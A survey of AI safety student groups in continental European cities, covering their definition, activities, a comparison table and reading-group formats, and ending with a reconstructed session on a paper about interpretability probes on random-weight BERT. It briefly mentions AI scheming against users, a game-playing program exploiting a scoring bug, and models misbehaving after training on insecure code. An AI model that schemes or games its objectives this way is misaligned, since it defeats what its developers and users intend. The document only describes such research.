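# AI safety student groups at continental European universities

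## What an AI safety student group is

An AI safety student group is a university group whose members learn about the serious harm advanced AI could do and how to prevent it. Students or doctoral researchers run it. In continental Europe, such groups meet in Zurich, Lausanne, Delft, Amsterdam, Groningen, Aachen and other cities.

AI Safety Saarland, a group led by students of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, western Germany, is a typical example of how students get involved. It began with an evening talk at which Jan Kirchner, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the subject and took questions. At the talk, the organisers also announced a "fellowship" for the semester, which in these groups usually means a short course that a small cohort of newcomers takes together. On 21–23 November 2025, students could then attend the group's local site for a worldwide hackathon, a contest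 in which teams build a small project in a few days. The organisers asked participants in AI Safety Saarland's *AI Security Hackathon* (2025) for technical skills but not for knowledge of biosecurity or cybersecurity. They provided pizza, and the best teams worldwide could win a trip to London.

### The subject, and why students take it up

AI safety covers research, policy and teaching aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Much of the technical work is called alignment. The British government's AI Security Institute describes alignment in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight.

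Jan Wehner, then a master's student in computer science and an organiser of the Delft group, gave an example of the difficulty in Delta's *Humans of TU Delft* in spring 2023. A programmer wants a program to play a video game well, but "well" is hard to define, so the programmer rewards a high score instead. The program happens on a bug that yields points, exploits it, and never learns to play. It has met the goal as written, but not the one the programmer intended. This is harmless in a game, but Wehner worries that the same gap could be catastrophic in a system that is very good at achieving its goals, because being better at pursuing a goal does not correct a mistake in it.

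Other dangers come from people who misuse AI. The Saarland hackathon dealt with attackers who use AI to find software vulnerabilities or create biological threats. AI governance is the part of the field concerned with law, policy, standards and international agreement. Some groups, including those in Amsterdam and Groningen, teach it in a separate course.

SAIGE (Safe AI Germany), a national organisation, lists the term "AI safety" among the risks to its plans. It says "safety" suggests industrial certification or data privacy to German engineers, so talented students may mistake the field for dull compliance work and stay away.

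A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Student groups are interested in these companies because they build the systems the groups worry about and also employ many of the people working on AI safety. Kirchner, the speaker in Saarbrücken, worked at OpenAI before Anthropic and studies how humans can supervise AI systems as those systems grow more capable.

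Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and act on their conclusions. Reducing risk from AI is one of its main causes, and several student groups began inside a local EA chapter or still belong to one. Safe AI Lausanne, for instance, is both a student association at the technical university EPFL and a "commission" of EA Lausanne.

Students can join without any of that background. Wehner told Delta that he had started out excited by what AI could do, grew concerned about the risks during his degree, and now wanted to do research on them; he did not mention effective altruism. Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, reported that the University of Amsterdam's AI courses did not cover AI safety when the group there began. Its co-founder Leonard Bereska asked lecturers one by one to include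 it, and some agreed. Bereska had expected researchers to come and was surprised by how many students did.

AI safety student groups in Europe provide meals for their members. Lucy and Josh, who founded a group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, suspect that free meals, which few clubs there can afford, helped to keep people coming (*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*).

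### Where the definition draws the line

A group counts as an AI safety student group if it is based at a university, is run mostly by students or doctoral researchers, and has AI safety as its main subject. Applying each criterion takes some interpretation.

A group counts as based at a university if its organisers and most of its audience study or work there, whether or not the university endorses it. Groningen's group, AISIG, tells applicants that its courses are not affiliated with the University of Groningen. Lucy and Josh chose not to register as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to book rooms. A group may also admit people from outside the university. AI Safety Aachen, a student-led group that aims to help students and academics in the city, holds free events that anyone can attend.

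Whether students run the group matters in practice because student organisers graduate. Lucy and Josh started their group in their final year and had to look for successors almost immediately, which they found hard even though they had expected this. A research institute or a charity can keep its staff for longer than a degree lasts.

A group can have AI safety as its main subject on paper but drift from it in practice. The founders in Vancouver welcomed every concern about AI, from deepfakes and autonomous weapons to human extinction, but meant to focus on catastrophe. Members worried about extinction were then outnumbered, and most of the others wanted to talk about present-day harms. The founders advise anyone starting a group to decide early which risks it is about. European groups also differ in scope. AISIG, for example, covers ethics and alignment alongside safety.

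Several other kinds of organisation resemble AI safety student groups. TUM.ai, at the Technical University of Munich, is student-run and has more than 90 active members, but it focuses on using AI. Its members work on applied projects with outside partners, hold large hackathons and run a programme for aspiring founders. When OpenAI opened an office in Munich, TUM.ai held an event with the company that drew more than 1,200 sign-ups. AI Safety Saarland also hosted a speaker from a frontier lab when it launched, but he spoke about how difficult it is to make frontier AI systems safe.

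The AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen works on AI safety, but students don't run it. ELLIS's *AI Safety and Alignment* describes it as a research group led by Maksym Andriushchenko, a machine learning researcher who has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, with four doctoral students. They study, among other things, how to align autonomous AI agents. Joining such a team normally requires getting a position in it, while most student groups ask for a sign-up form or, at most, a short application.

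National organisations work one level above student groups. SAIGE, which started in January 2026, runs a research programme for people in German cities without a local group and has been helping new groups to start in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. Its director, Jessica Pu Wang, presents it as a stable alternative to "volatile student initiatives". The two levels still share people. Manon Kempermann, who founded AI Safety Saarland, became SAIGE's technical lead and used the Saarland research programme as the model for the national one. The Netherlands has a counterpart in the Dutch Network for AI Safety, which was launched at the *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening co-hosted by BlueDot Impact, whose introductory courses are the most widely copied.

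AI safety student groups mainly teach, which distinguishes them from protest groups. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* (2026) lists PauseAI as an activist movement with local chapters that explains the danger to the public and presses leaders to coordinate on a way to halt AI development. AISIG, a student group, explicitly says that it does not oppose AI and wants to guide its development responsibly. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, an overview of the field in the Netherlands, also distinguishes university groups from advocacy organisations, although PauseAI and groups from five Dutch university cities sent people to the same forum. AI Safety Aachen names advocacy, alongside a career, as one way its members might later contribute.

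### Three hard cases

On present evidence, the Zürich AI Alignment Group fits the definition, although it describes itself as made up of "students, researchers and professionals". Professionals can attend or help without running a group. The group offers an introductory course every semester, and the hosts of an *AI Safety Intro Evening* in the main building of ETH Zurich, held to attract people to that kind of course, called themselves a group of students. The case is close because Zurich AI Safety, apparently the same circle under a newer name, also co-hosted BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* for people from Switzerland and the wider German-speaking region. If working professionals came to do most of the organising, "city group" would be the better description.

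The Amsterdam group is easier to classify. Bereska and several other doctoral researchers founded it in September 2023, and because Dutch doctoral researchers are usually university employees, one could call it a staff initiative. The definition includes doctoral researchers because, like student organisers, they bring peers together outside the curriculum and leave after a few years. AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* now lists a master's student in AI as one of three directors. The group does some work that normally belongs to a department, since it supervises master's theses on AI safety and has a small team of master's students doing research under an experienced supervisor. This makes it unusually academic for a student group, but it still calls itself a community of students and researchers and spends much of its effort on courses for beginners.

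The third case is *AI Safety Readings* in Denmark, a series of Monday meetings run by the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab at the University of Southern Denmark. At each meeting, one person presents a recent paper. The spring 2026 programme ranged from methods for reading a model's internal states to tests of whether AI agents scheme against their users. Everyone is welcome, whatever their background. A visitor might notice little difference between these meetings and Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Safety Reading Group* (2026), which began in March 2026, meets every other Wednesday and is also open to all, except that the Danish meetings start at 2 pm and the Lausanne ones at 6:30 pm. The Danish meetings fall outside the definition because a research lab runs them, and they would end if the lab lost interest, even if students wanted them to continue. This doesn't matter to a newcomer looking for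 somewhere to read papers, but it matters when counting student groups, because including every open lab seminar would make the list much longer.

### How the form spread, and what the groups do

AI safety student groups are a recent development. In 2021 organisers in Cambridge, England, piloted a course of weekly readings and discussions on AI safety, which students elsewhere could then run with only a room and a discussion leader. American universities adopted it quickly. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a reading group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations within three months in 2022. Their version of the course drew more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 were still attending when the update was written. The Delft group followed around the end of 2022 and Amsterdam's in September 2023. Open Philanthropy, an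 American grantmaker, provided most of the funding for organisers until it handed that work to Kairos, a non-profit whose Pathfinder Fellowship gives them funding and mentors. In its autumn 2025 round Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, announced a search for students willing to start groups at the dozens of strong universities that still had none. Kairos, which had just raised $50 million, said it was increasing its commitment to university groups. It made this decision because it estimated that the most promising people in its programmes now begin to contribute within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it had previously expected. This estimate is a funder's judgement of its own best participants, and is weak evidence about the average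 member.

The groups describe their work in similar words. The Delft AI Safety Initiative promises to educate, develop skills and connect people, and AISIG lists education, research, outreach and networking. In practice, most of the groups read, teach, build and connect people.

In reading groups, members go through recent research together. The organisers of Zurich AI Safety's *Paper Reading Group* recommend some machine learning experience and suggest the introductory course as preparation. At one session, a co-author presented a new paper on "scheming", which is when a model covertly pursues its own aims.

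The groups' teaching is for beginners. The *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL ran on four Thursday evenings in the spring of 2026. To avoid homework, participants read for 40 minutes in the room and then discussed what they had read.

Building means making something, most often at a hackathon. At EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon*, which began on 31 October 2025, teams had 48 hours to produce a forecasting model, a policy brief or similar work on where AI is heading, and had to submit a written report.

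The groups connect people through talks, panels and the drinks afterwards. AI Safety Saarland held a *Semester Kickoff* in April 2026, for which 78 people registered. Three researchers from the region sat on a panel and were asked, among other things, whether keeping a human in the loop is only "safety theater".

One organiser can do all of this in a single academic year. By his own account, Bereska ran the Amsterdam side of a talk and discussion with OpenAI in September 2023 and helped organise a panel on AI risks in October. In December he came second at an AI safety hackathon in Delft, and from January to March he helped run reading groups for beginners in Amsterdam.

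## Which groups exist, city by city

The closest thing to a register of these groups is *In-person AI safety communities*, last updated on 30 March 2026. It lists roughly twenty groups at universities in continental Europe. Every entry has an activity level, and three of the twenty, in Würzburg, Uppsala and Rotterdam, are marked inactive. For several small groups this label is the only recent evidence of activity, but it is crude. Utrecht's group is marked "very active" although it has no website, while AI Safety Saarland, which held a large semester kickoff in April 2026, is marked only "active".

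Figures for size need similar care, because a member on Meetup, a site for finding local groups, may have joined years ago and never attended. Event pages often show how many people "went", but that number probably counts registrations rather than attendance. The groups in Delft and Amsterdam have the best-documented beginnings, because campus journalists interviewed an organiser in each city and reported a starting date and size.

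### Zurich and Lausanne

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) was originally called the Zürich AI Alignment Group (ZAIA). ZAIA and ZAIS used almost identical invitations for *AI Futures Unplugged*, an open summer meetup on the grounds of the city's old barracks, which confirms that they are the same group. The group was using its new name by 2025, when it hosted the first Zurich AI Safety Day with BlueDot Impact. Its public pages don't list its founders or founding year.

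Attendance is the best guide to the size of Zurich AI Safety. Its summer meetup drew 57 people, and a session of its paper group drew 23. More than 65 people had signed up on its spring 2026 Luma calendar for an evening on forecasting transformative AI, which was close to full. Another evening in the series had only a handful of sign-ups, and a later copy of the calendar shows an evening with about 30. People often sign up late, so the low counts are weak evidence of turnout. The high counts suggest that the group can fill a good-sized room when the topic appeals.

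Zurich AI Safety shares that calendar with other hosts. Effective Altruism Switzerland hosted one of the discussion evenings, as well as a film night at PEAKS, a coworking space for people in AI safety and effective altruism. A biosecurity group from Basel used the calendar to advertise an online discussion. Someone who goes to all of these events might find it hard to say which organisation they belong to, so anyone counting Zurich "members" would first have to decide where such people belong.

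The largest event connected with the group is a conference. The organisers reported in their announcement of Swiss AI Safety Days (2026) that the 2025 edition, evidently the Zurich AI Safety Day, drew more than 200 participants and more than 20 organisations. Participants rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average, and 80% left with "concrete next steps". The organisers were also advertising the next edition, and they did not say how many people had answered the survey. They scheduled the 2026 edition for 7–8 November at ETH Zurich and hoped for more than 300 people. These figures do not measure the student group itself, because the organisers invited founders, start-ups and senior professionals as well as students to the 2025 event.

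Lausanne's group is smaller and has also dropped "alignment" from its name, changing from Lausanne AI Alignment to Safe AI Lausanne. It draws students from EPFL and the University of Lausanne next door. Under the group's old name, Romain Graux hosted its *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, a 48-hour event on failures that arise when several AI systems interact.

Under its new name, Safe AI Lausanne has brought in established researchers. One March, it held a panel with two EPFL professors, Carmela Troncoso and Sabine Süsstrunk, who was also president of the Swiss Science Council. An engineer from the AI security company Lakera and a co-director of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance also took part.

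Safe AI Lausanne's regular meetings are small. Seven people went to the reading group it launched on 18 March 2026. The *AI Safety Fellowship*, which ran at EPFL from 19 March to 16 April, had 16 participants, but the invitation doesn't name a host, so another organisation may have run it. If the same people went to both, the regulars in Lausanne would number in the teens.

### Delft and Amsterdam

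The Delft AI Safety Initiative must have started around December 2022. In an interview with Delta, Jan Wehner called the group "about four months old". The interview ends with a note about an open letter from the week before, which asked AI labs to pause the training of new systems for at least six months. That letter came out in late March 2023.

Three master's students and two bachelor's students ran it at that point, having met through a shared interest in the subject. Wehner thought roughly 20 to 30 people were actively involved. In their first four months, the organisers had held two hackathons and begun a second round of their introductory course. They also met weekly to study a single topic in depth.

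What happened afterwards is less clear. Delft had another AI safety hackathon in December 2023, and the directory has the group as active in March 2026, but there is no newer estimate of its size. At least one early organiser moved on to the group in Amsterdam. Patrik Bartak, who had helped to coordinate the Delft initiative and led reading groups there, became an adviser to AI Safety Amsterdam. (Anyone searching for the Delft group by its abbreviation, DAISI, will also find one in Durham, England.)

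Leonard Bereska and several fellow doctoral researchers at the University of Amsterdam founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam in September 2023. Bereska told Stoop that the "wake-up call" had come from the rapid progress of language models such as ChatGPT and from a public letter about the danger to humanity, which researchers at the university had signed. Within a year the group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral researchers. Stoop credits word of mouth on the science campus and the lecturers who agreed to teach the subject. It is unclear whether the 60 came regularly or had only joined, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Delft's 20 to 30.

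The group now usually calls itself AI Safety Amsterdam, and the founders seem to have handed over much of the work. It has three directors: Andreea Ioana Chivu for operations, Julia Belloni for research, and Ana Paula Castillo, whose background is in marketing and behavioural science, for communication. The page that introduces them still lists Bereska as supervisor of the team of master's students who study the inner workings of neural networks, but the group's front page, *AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam*, lists Leon Eshuijs, who presumably took over. Many student groups end after this kind of turnover, but Amsterdam's has so far continued.

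Its research plans have moved more slowly. In 2024 Bereska hoped to set up a mentoring programme pairing experienced researchers with students. AI Safety Amsterdam's *Research Hub* now offers something similar. Students can join a research team or bring their own idea, and the organisers look for a supervisor. So far the hub has one supervisor, Eshuijs, and one project, which is still in progress.

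The group still has a presence at the University of Amsterdam. The university's web page *Local AI Initiatives* covers seminars and meetups, most of them organised by academic staff, and includes a long plan for an AI safety initiative. The page doesn't name the initiative, but the plan closely matches the Amsterdam group's programme, with a technical course, a governance course, hackathons, talks and a research group. The plan also includes a social gathering every two weeks and joint events with other universities. AI Safety Amsterdam invited applications for its two courses by 22 February but didn't give the year, so the most reliable date for recent activity is March 2026, when the directory listed the group as "active".

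### The other Dutch groups

The Netherlands has more university groups than any other country in continental Europe. *In-person AI safety communities* lists seven Dutch cities besides Delft and Amsterdam.

AI Safety Initiative Groningen looks the most substantial of the seven. The directory's editors rate it "very active" and mention a research hub. A separate directory on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the group's workshops, talks, hackathons and a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. That is the early name of the standard introductory course, so the entry is probably some years old. It includes no founding date or member count.

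The Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative introduce themselves on the same forum with the same three sentences, apart from the name, and the first sentence closely follows Groningen's wording. Dutch organisers evidently borrow from one another, so it is hard to tell from a listing how much a group does. Tilburg's organisers add that they focus mainly on AI governance, which suits a university known for law and the social sciences. Eindhoven's entry gives an address on the technical university's campus. The directory listed both groups as active in March 2026.

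Utrecht and Nijmegen have groups without websites. The Utrecht students discuss research and work through BlueDot Impact's courses. The Nijmegen group, at Radboud University, is called Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies, but the directory lists AI safety as its main focus. In Maastricht, a local group reads books and papers together and hosts talks. The directory lists it as "semi-active" and doesn't describe it as a student group.

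In Rotterdam, students at Erasmus University ran Positive Impact Society Erasmus, which taught AI safety alongside other subjects and leaned towards governance. It is the only Dutch group listed as inactive. Many groups are within an hour or two of each other by train, so a student whose group closes can still reach another.

### Germany

Students at RWTH Aachen, the city's technical university, organise AI Safety Aachen, which has 47 members on Meetup. The directory's editors rated the group "very active" in March 2026. According to its Meetup page, the group offers courses, hackathons, discussions and help with long-term plans for contributing to the field.

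AI Safety Würzburg describes itself in nearly the same words, with the name of the city changed. One group must have copied from the other, or both from a common template. The Würzburg group was inactive by March 2026, but its forum entry still reads as though it were recruiting, so a listing there doesn't show that a group is still active.

Manon Kempermann founded AI Safety Saarland at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. The group was running by November 2025, when it hosted a site for the worldwide hackathon. Its most recent dated event is the April 2026 semester kickoff, which had 78 registrations. Attendance was probably lower, but that is still a strong response for a young group in a small city.

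Tübingen has a student group as well as the professional research group that Maksym Andriushchenko leads. The directory describes AI Safety Tübingen as a "very active" student-led initiative that organises talks and a reading group. The two groups are probably connected in some way, but the entry doesn't mention the researchers.

Two reading groups have started in Bonn, but neither is clearly a student group. One came out of the local effective altruism chapter, EA Bonn, which invited people to the university's law building for the kickoff of an AI safety "spin-off" that would meet about every two weeks. The invitation is undated, and the organisers had not yet settled the details when they wrote it.

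Florian Mai became a junior research group leader at the University of Bonn in January 2025 and founded the mAI alignment lab, which opened a reading group on recent alignment papers on 19 February 2025. The lab also announced a seminar on the ethics of artificial general intelligence for that summer and started a practical course on alignment on 27 October. Students in Bonn could therefore study AI safety for their degree before they had a well-established group of their own, whereas in Amsterdam the student group came first.

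SAIGE has been helping new groups start in cities including Bonn and Frankfurt, but only Frankfurt has an entry in *In-person AI safety communities*. Frankfurt AI Safety is a "very active" local community that meets every two weeks and is open to everyone. Berlin's network holds talks and meetups about once a month and is also for residents in general.

### Gothenburg, Budapest and the French ENS schools

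Students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden run AI Safety Gothenburg, the largest student group outside the Netherlands and Switzerland by Meetup membership. It has 213 members on the site, more than four times as many as Aachen. The count accumulates as students come and go, so attendance at a typical workshop is surely far lower. The group holds a workshop every two weeks. Some are crash courses on technical concepts or close readings of a research agenda, and others cover career planning or how AI might change society. The group was active in March 2026.

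The directory lists a second Swedish group, at Uppsala University, as inactive because its original organiser no longer had time for it. In Norway, students at the University of Bergen hold weekly meetups and offer courses, and the directory lists their group as active.

The Budapest AI Safety Group appears to have become AI Safety Hungary, since the two describe their purpose in almost identical terms. Both support "students and professionals" through courses, events, hackathons and free one-to-one mentoring. AI Safety Hungary was "very active" in March 2026. It is a borderline case of a student group because it also serves professionals and is now named after the whole country. The directory lists an active collective of researchers and students at the University of Barcelona and an active student group at the University of Trieste.

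The best-known student initiative in France is EffiSciences, founded by students of the country's four écoles normales supérieures (ENS), small and very selective state schools that train many French academics. *In-person AI safety communities* does not list it. The directory's French entries are AI Safety Paris, a community of people who already work in the field, and a busy French-language chat server. The directory is therefore incomplete, which is a reason for caution about the three cities that follow.

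### Munich, Stockholm and Copenhagen

None of these large university cities has an active AI safety student group in the directory. This is weak evidence that no groups exist, because the directory also omits EffiSciences and both Bonn reading groups. A few students who organise over a chat group and book a seminar room would leave almost no public trace. We can, however, identify others who do AI safety work in each city.

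The directory lists Munich AI Alignment, a hub for research, coworking and reading, as inactive. The organisers of an online reading group on Meetup say they may add in-person meetings in Munich if enough people are interested and they can find a room. The group meets by video every two weeks, accepts people from any background and keeps a waiting list to keep the discussion small. Munich students can also apply to SAIGE's research programme for places without a local group. The city's big student AI association, TUM.ai, focuses on AI applications.

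In Stockholm, a city group takes the place of a student group. Stockholm AI Safety welcomes students and anyone else curious about the effects of AI on society, from developers to policymakers, and meets every other Wednesday evening. It had existed for a few years before it joined Meetup, where its events have included a lecture, a reading group on preparing for an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI improves AI) and a workshop on Europe's plans for AI. With the Uppsala group dormant, it is probably also the closest option for students in Uppsala. Lund AI Safety, in the south of Sweden, is a similar but much smaller group, with 15 members and no events scheduled.

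AI safety activity in Copenhagen mainly involves people who are not students. AI Safety Danmark is a national discussion group with a Facebook page. The AISafety.com Reading Group, an online group whose contact is Søren Elverlin, directs its participants to that page.

Denmark has also had three small gatherings on AI safety in recent years. Organisers built on these to plan the Danish AI Safety Conference, the first national conference on the subject, for a Saturday in late August 2026. Attendance was free, with room for 60 people. The organisers chose the weekend between the summer holidays and the autumn semester so that students and people with weekday jobs could both come. The programme had technical talks in the morning and governance in the afternoon, followed by five-minute talks that anyone could sign up to give on the day.

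The Danish AI Safety Conference was held at a company's premises in Brøndby, a suburb of Copenhagen. At one point before the event, 17 people had registered. The keynote speaker was Rasmus Herlo, an assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen, so at least one academic there is willing to speak publicly about AI safety.

Another speaker, Lukas Galke Poech of the University of Southern Denmark, is the contact for the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab. The lab's open Monday readings are the most regular university meetings on AI safety in Denmark, with sessions scheduled up to 27 April 2026. The university's main campus is in Odense, well over an hour from Copenhagen by train, so the readings are of little use to students in the capital unless they can join remotely.

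### The groups side by side

An asterisk marks an entry based only on directory listings, and a dash means the founding year is unknown. "Directory" in the last column means the latest date comes from the update of 30 March 2026. The table leaves out city groups that don't claim to be based at a university, but includes Budapest and the lab in Bonn as borderline cases.

| City | Group | Founded | Main activities | Last dated activity |
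|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Zurich AI Safety | – | Course, paper group, open meetups | Conference planned for 7–8 November 2026 |
| Lausanne | Safe AI Lausanne | – | Reading group, panels | Reading group from 18 March 2026 |
| Delft | Delft AI Safety Initiative | About December 2022 | Course, hackathons | Directory: active |
| Amsterdam | AI Safety Amsterdam | September 2023 | Two courses, talks, student research | Directory: active |
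| Groningen | AI Safety Initiative Groningen | – | Courses, talks, research hub | Directory: very active |
| Eindhoven* | Eindhoven AI Safety Team | – | Discussion | Directory: active |
| Tilburg* | Tilburg AI Safety Initiative | – | Discussion, mainly of governance | Directory: active |
| Utrecht* | AI Safety Utrecht | – | BlueDot Impact courses, discussion | Directory: very active |
| Nijmegen* | Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies | – | Not described | Directory: active |
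| Rotterdam* | Positive Impact Society Erasmus | – | Teaching, mainly on governance | Directory: inactive |
| Aachen | AI Safety Aachen | – | Courses, hackathons, discussions | Directory: very active |
| Würzburg* | AI Safety Würzburg | – | Learning about AI risks | Directory: inactive |
| Saarbrücken | AI Safety Saarland | By November 2025 | Fellowship, hackathon, panels | Semester kickoff, April 2026 |
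| Tübingen* | AI Safety Tübingen | – | Talks, reading group | Directory: very active |
| Bonn | mAI alignment lab (not student-run) | January 2025 | Reading group, university courses | Course began 27 October 2025 |
| Gothenburg | AI Safety Gothenburg | – | Fortnightly workshops | Directory: active |
| Uppsala* | AI Safety Uppsala | – | Not described | Directory: inactive |
| Bergen* | AI Safety Bergen | – | Weekly meetups, courses | Directory: active |
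| Budapest* | AI Safety Hungary | – | Courses, hackathons, mentoring | Directory: very active |
| Barcelona* | AI Safety Barcelona | – | Not described | Directory: active |
| Trieste* | AI Safety Roundtable | – | Not described | Directory: active |
| French ENS schools | EffiSciences | – | Student association | None |

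## Reading groups

A reading group is an open-ended series of meetings, each to discuss a different text. Someone who misses a month can come back without having fallen behind. A course, by contrast, has a fixed order of topics, an end date and the same small group every week.

Organisers use the term "reading group" loosely. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) takes small sections through a set eight-week curriculum, and its organisers call it an "introductory reading group". The organisers of the *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL advertised it as a "technical reading group", although it had four set topics and they asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three of the four evenings. Both are really courses, in which organisers can assume no prior knowledge and build on earlier sessions, whereas each session of a reading group has to suit whoever turns up.

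### What organisers have to choose

Organisers have to choose when people do the reading. In *How to run a high-energy reading group*, Tessa A (2021) describes how assigning it as homework goes wrong, with six people at a table, two of whom have only skimmed the text and two of whom haven't read it, and nobody quite sure what to talk about. The organiser of a weekly lunchtime club outside AI safety estimates in *How to Run a Weekly Paper Club (and Build a Learning Community)* that skipping the reading removes at least 80% of the value of the discussion. That is one person's impression, but plenty of organisers also think it important to read beforehand. AI Safety Poland, for instance, asks people to read the paper before they join its online reading club.

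A group can instead read the text together in silence during the meeting. *Advanced Reading Group*, a template web page for student groups to fill in, sets aside about 45 minutes of a 90-minute meeting for this. Everyone then starts the discussion with the text fresh in mind, but only half the meeting is left, and 45 minutes is too short to read a long technical paper.

Student organisers at Harvard tried both take-home and in-session reading for their introductory course. Two of them, Sam and Xander, felt that in-session reading worked better than the take-home readings of spring 2022, according to *AGISF adaptation for in person groups*. People seemed more energetic, possibly because silent reading alternated with discussion. Participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but *AGISF adaptation for in person groups* also credits smooth logistics, good facilitators, selective admissions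 and printed readings, so the rating can't show how much the reading format contributed.

Zurich AI Safety asks participants to read little and introduces the material with a talk. For a spring 2026 session on Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, the group suggested four sections of the report and promised a summary before the discussion. For an evening on whether to pause frontier AI development, its *Paper Discussion Group* offered five texts, for and against, and invited people to pick one or none. This suits busy students, but participants may have no text in common, so the discussion depends heavily on the host's introduction.

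Organisers also decide whom to invite. Besides machine learning experience and the introductory course, Zurich AI Safety recommends some background in AI security, because its discussions rely on the field's key terms. Anyone unsure can check how much of the course syllabus is familiar. The invitations list no checks on applicants' backgrounds, so students appear to decide for themselves whether they are prepared. Some may misjudge this, with modest students staying away unnecessarily and overconfident ones struggling to follow the discussion.

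Safe AI Lausanne asks less of people who attend its open fortnightly group, noting only that some knowledge of modern AI would help. Open groups attract people who might never have applied for anything, but someone has to support them. Ninell, who ran a summer reading group in Berkeley that people kept joining, concluded that turning less committed members into very committed ones takes a lot of work.

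In the academic year 2024–25, AISIG in Groningen tried sorting students by interest. Its *Research & Discussion Groups* covered interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), governance and privacy, and a mixture of neuroscience and alignment. Each group was to meet every two weeks for about two hours, guided by at least one expert or experienced student. Students of all levels could join. A law student could discuss governance without having to read papers on neural circuits, but the scheme needs three capable guides instead of one.

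Reading groups also have to decide whether someone will present the text. At the online AISafety.com Reading Group, people chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises the paper for about 20 minutes, and the group discusses it and then picks the next text. A summary helps people who haven't read the paper follow the discussion, but it also weakens their incentive to read it. It also takes time, which matters in a short session like the one-hour meeting the Lamarr Institute advertised in Bonn for 12 May 2026. The best presenters can add something that isn't in the text. When Zurich AI Safety discussed a paper on "subliminal learning", in which language models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, the session also covered Isaia Gisler's unfinished research on the same phenomenon.

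Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Reading Group*, an earlier series, relied more on its members, who wrote questions in a shared document before each session. The group first cleared up what members hadn't understood, then discussed the paper's strengths, weaknesses and implications. This order makes it easier for beginners to ask basic questions, because everyone else is asking them too.

Finally, organisers choose between new papers and standard ones. BLISS Berlin, a student AI club, moved from older papers to newer ones in its *BLISS Reading Group*, a series on technical alignment led by Craig Dickson. The series opened on 8 December with a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback, the method behind most chatbots. It closed on 9 February with a 2025 paper showing that a model trained only to write insecure computer code can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, as BLISS Berlin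 explained in its invitation. A reader who came every week would have met each idea before the papers that depend on it, but latecomers to an ordered series miss the foundations, as they would in a course. The first session had 17 registrations and the next had seven, though two sessions are too few to show a trend.

AI Spring Amsterdam, a weekly group separate from the city's student initiative, rotates through foundations, the state of the art, safety and a free topic. It pairs each paper with an easier companion, such as a blog post or video.

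At the University of Southern Denmark, the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab reads mostly new work. Its schedule for February to April 2026 has nine titled sessions, shared among eight presenters. The presenter on 2 March was evidently Annemette Brok Pirchert, whom the lab's *Team* page lists as a doctoral student who started in February. Explaining a paper to colleagues within weeks of arriving is good training for a new researcher, but visitors can find it hard to keep up, as one of the papers shows.

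### One session: the dead salmon

On 16 February 2026, a presenter listed only as Andor led the AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's group through *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The lab publishes no minutes and the paper has since been revised, so the account below describes how a session on the revised version would naturally run.

The presenter starts with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity correlated with the emotions in the pictures. A scan contains a huge number of spots, and if you test each one separately at the usual threshold, about one in twenty will pass by chance. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for this.

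Interpretability researchers search through many internal measurements for ones that match a concept, so their methods might find things that aren't there. Checking for this requires a case where there is nothing to find. A neural network passes numbers through layers of adjustable weights, which training sets to useful values. If a researcher fills those weights with random numbers instead, the network has learned nothing, and any method that still "discovers" knowledge in it has failed the test.

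The presenter then goes through an experiment on BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether a review is positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and at no layer could they statistically distinguish the real model from the random ones. Beating guessing was therefore not enough to show that the network represents sentiment.

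A probe can work on an untrained network because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Different words still produce different numbers, and the probe, which is trained, can learn which numbers tend to go with praise. Its success may therefore come mostly from the probe and the words rather than from anything BERT learned. A standard statistical correction fixes the salmon's problem but not this one, because the results really are far better than chance, and chance is the wrong baseline.

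*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained model with the random networks as a remedy. If a researcher makes B random copies and k of them score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1). This estimates how likely such a result would be if training had made no difference. With 100 copies, the trained model must outscore at least 96 for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05. With 20 copies, it must outscore all 20, which gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

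When the researchers probed for parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on), the middle layers still did better than the random networks, though by a much smaller margin than over the simple baseline.

Once the basics are clear, the group can argue. A sceptic might point out that failing to tell two things apart doesn't prove they are the same, and that on sentiment the later layers did drift upwards compared with the random models. Another member might say that the field just needs better methods. The researchers reply that many of the better methods so far are statistical fixes of this kind, applied case by case.

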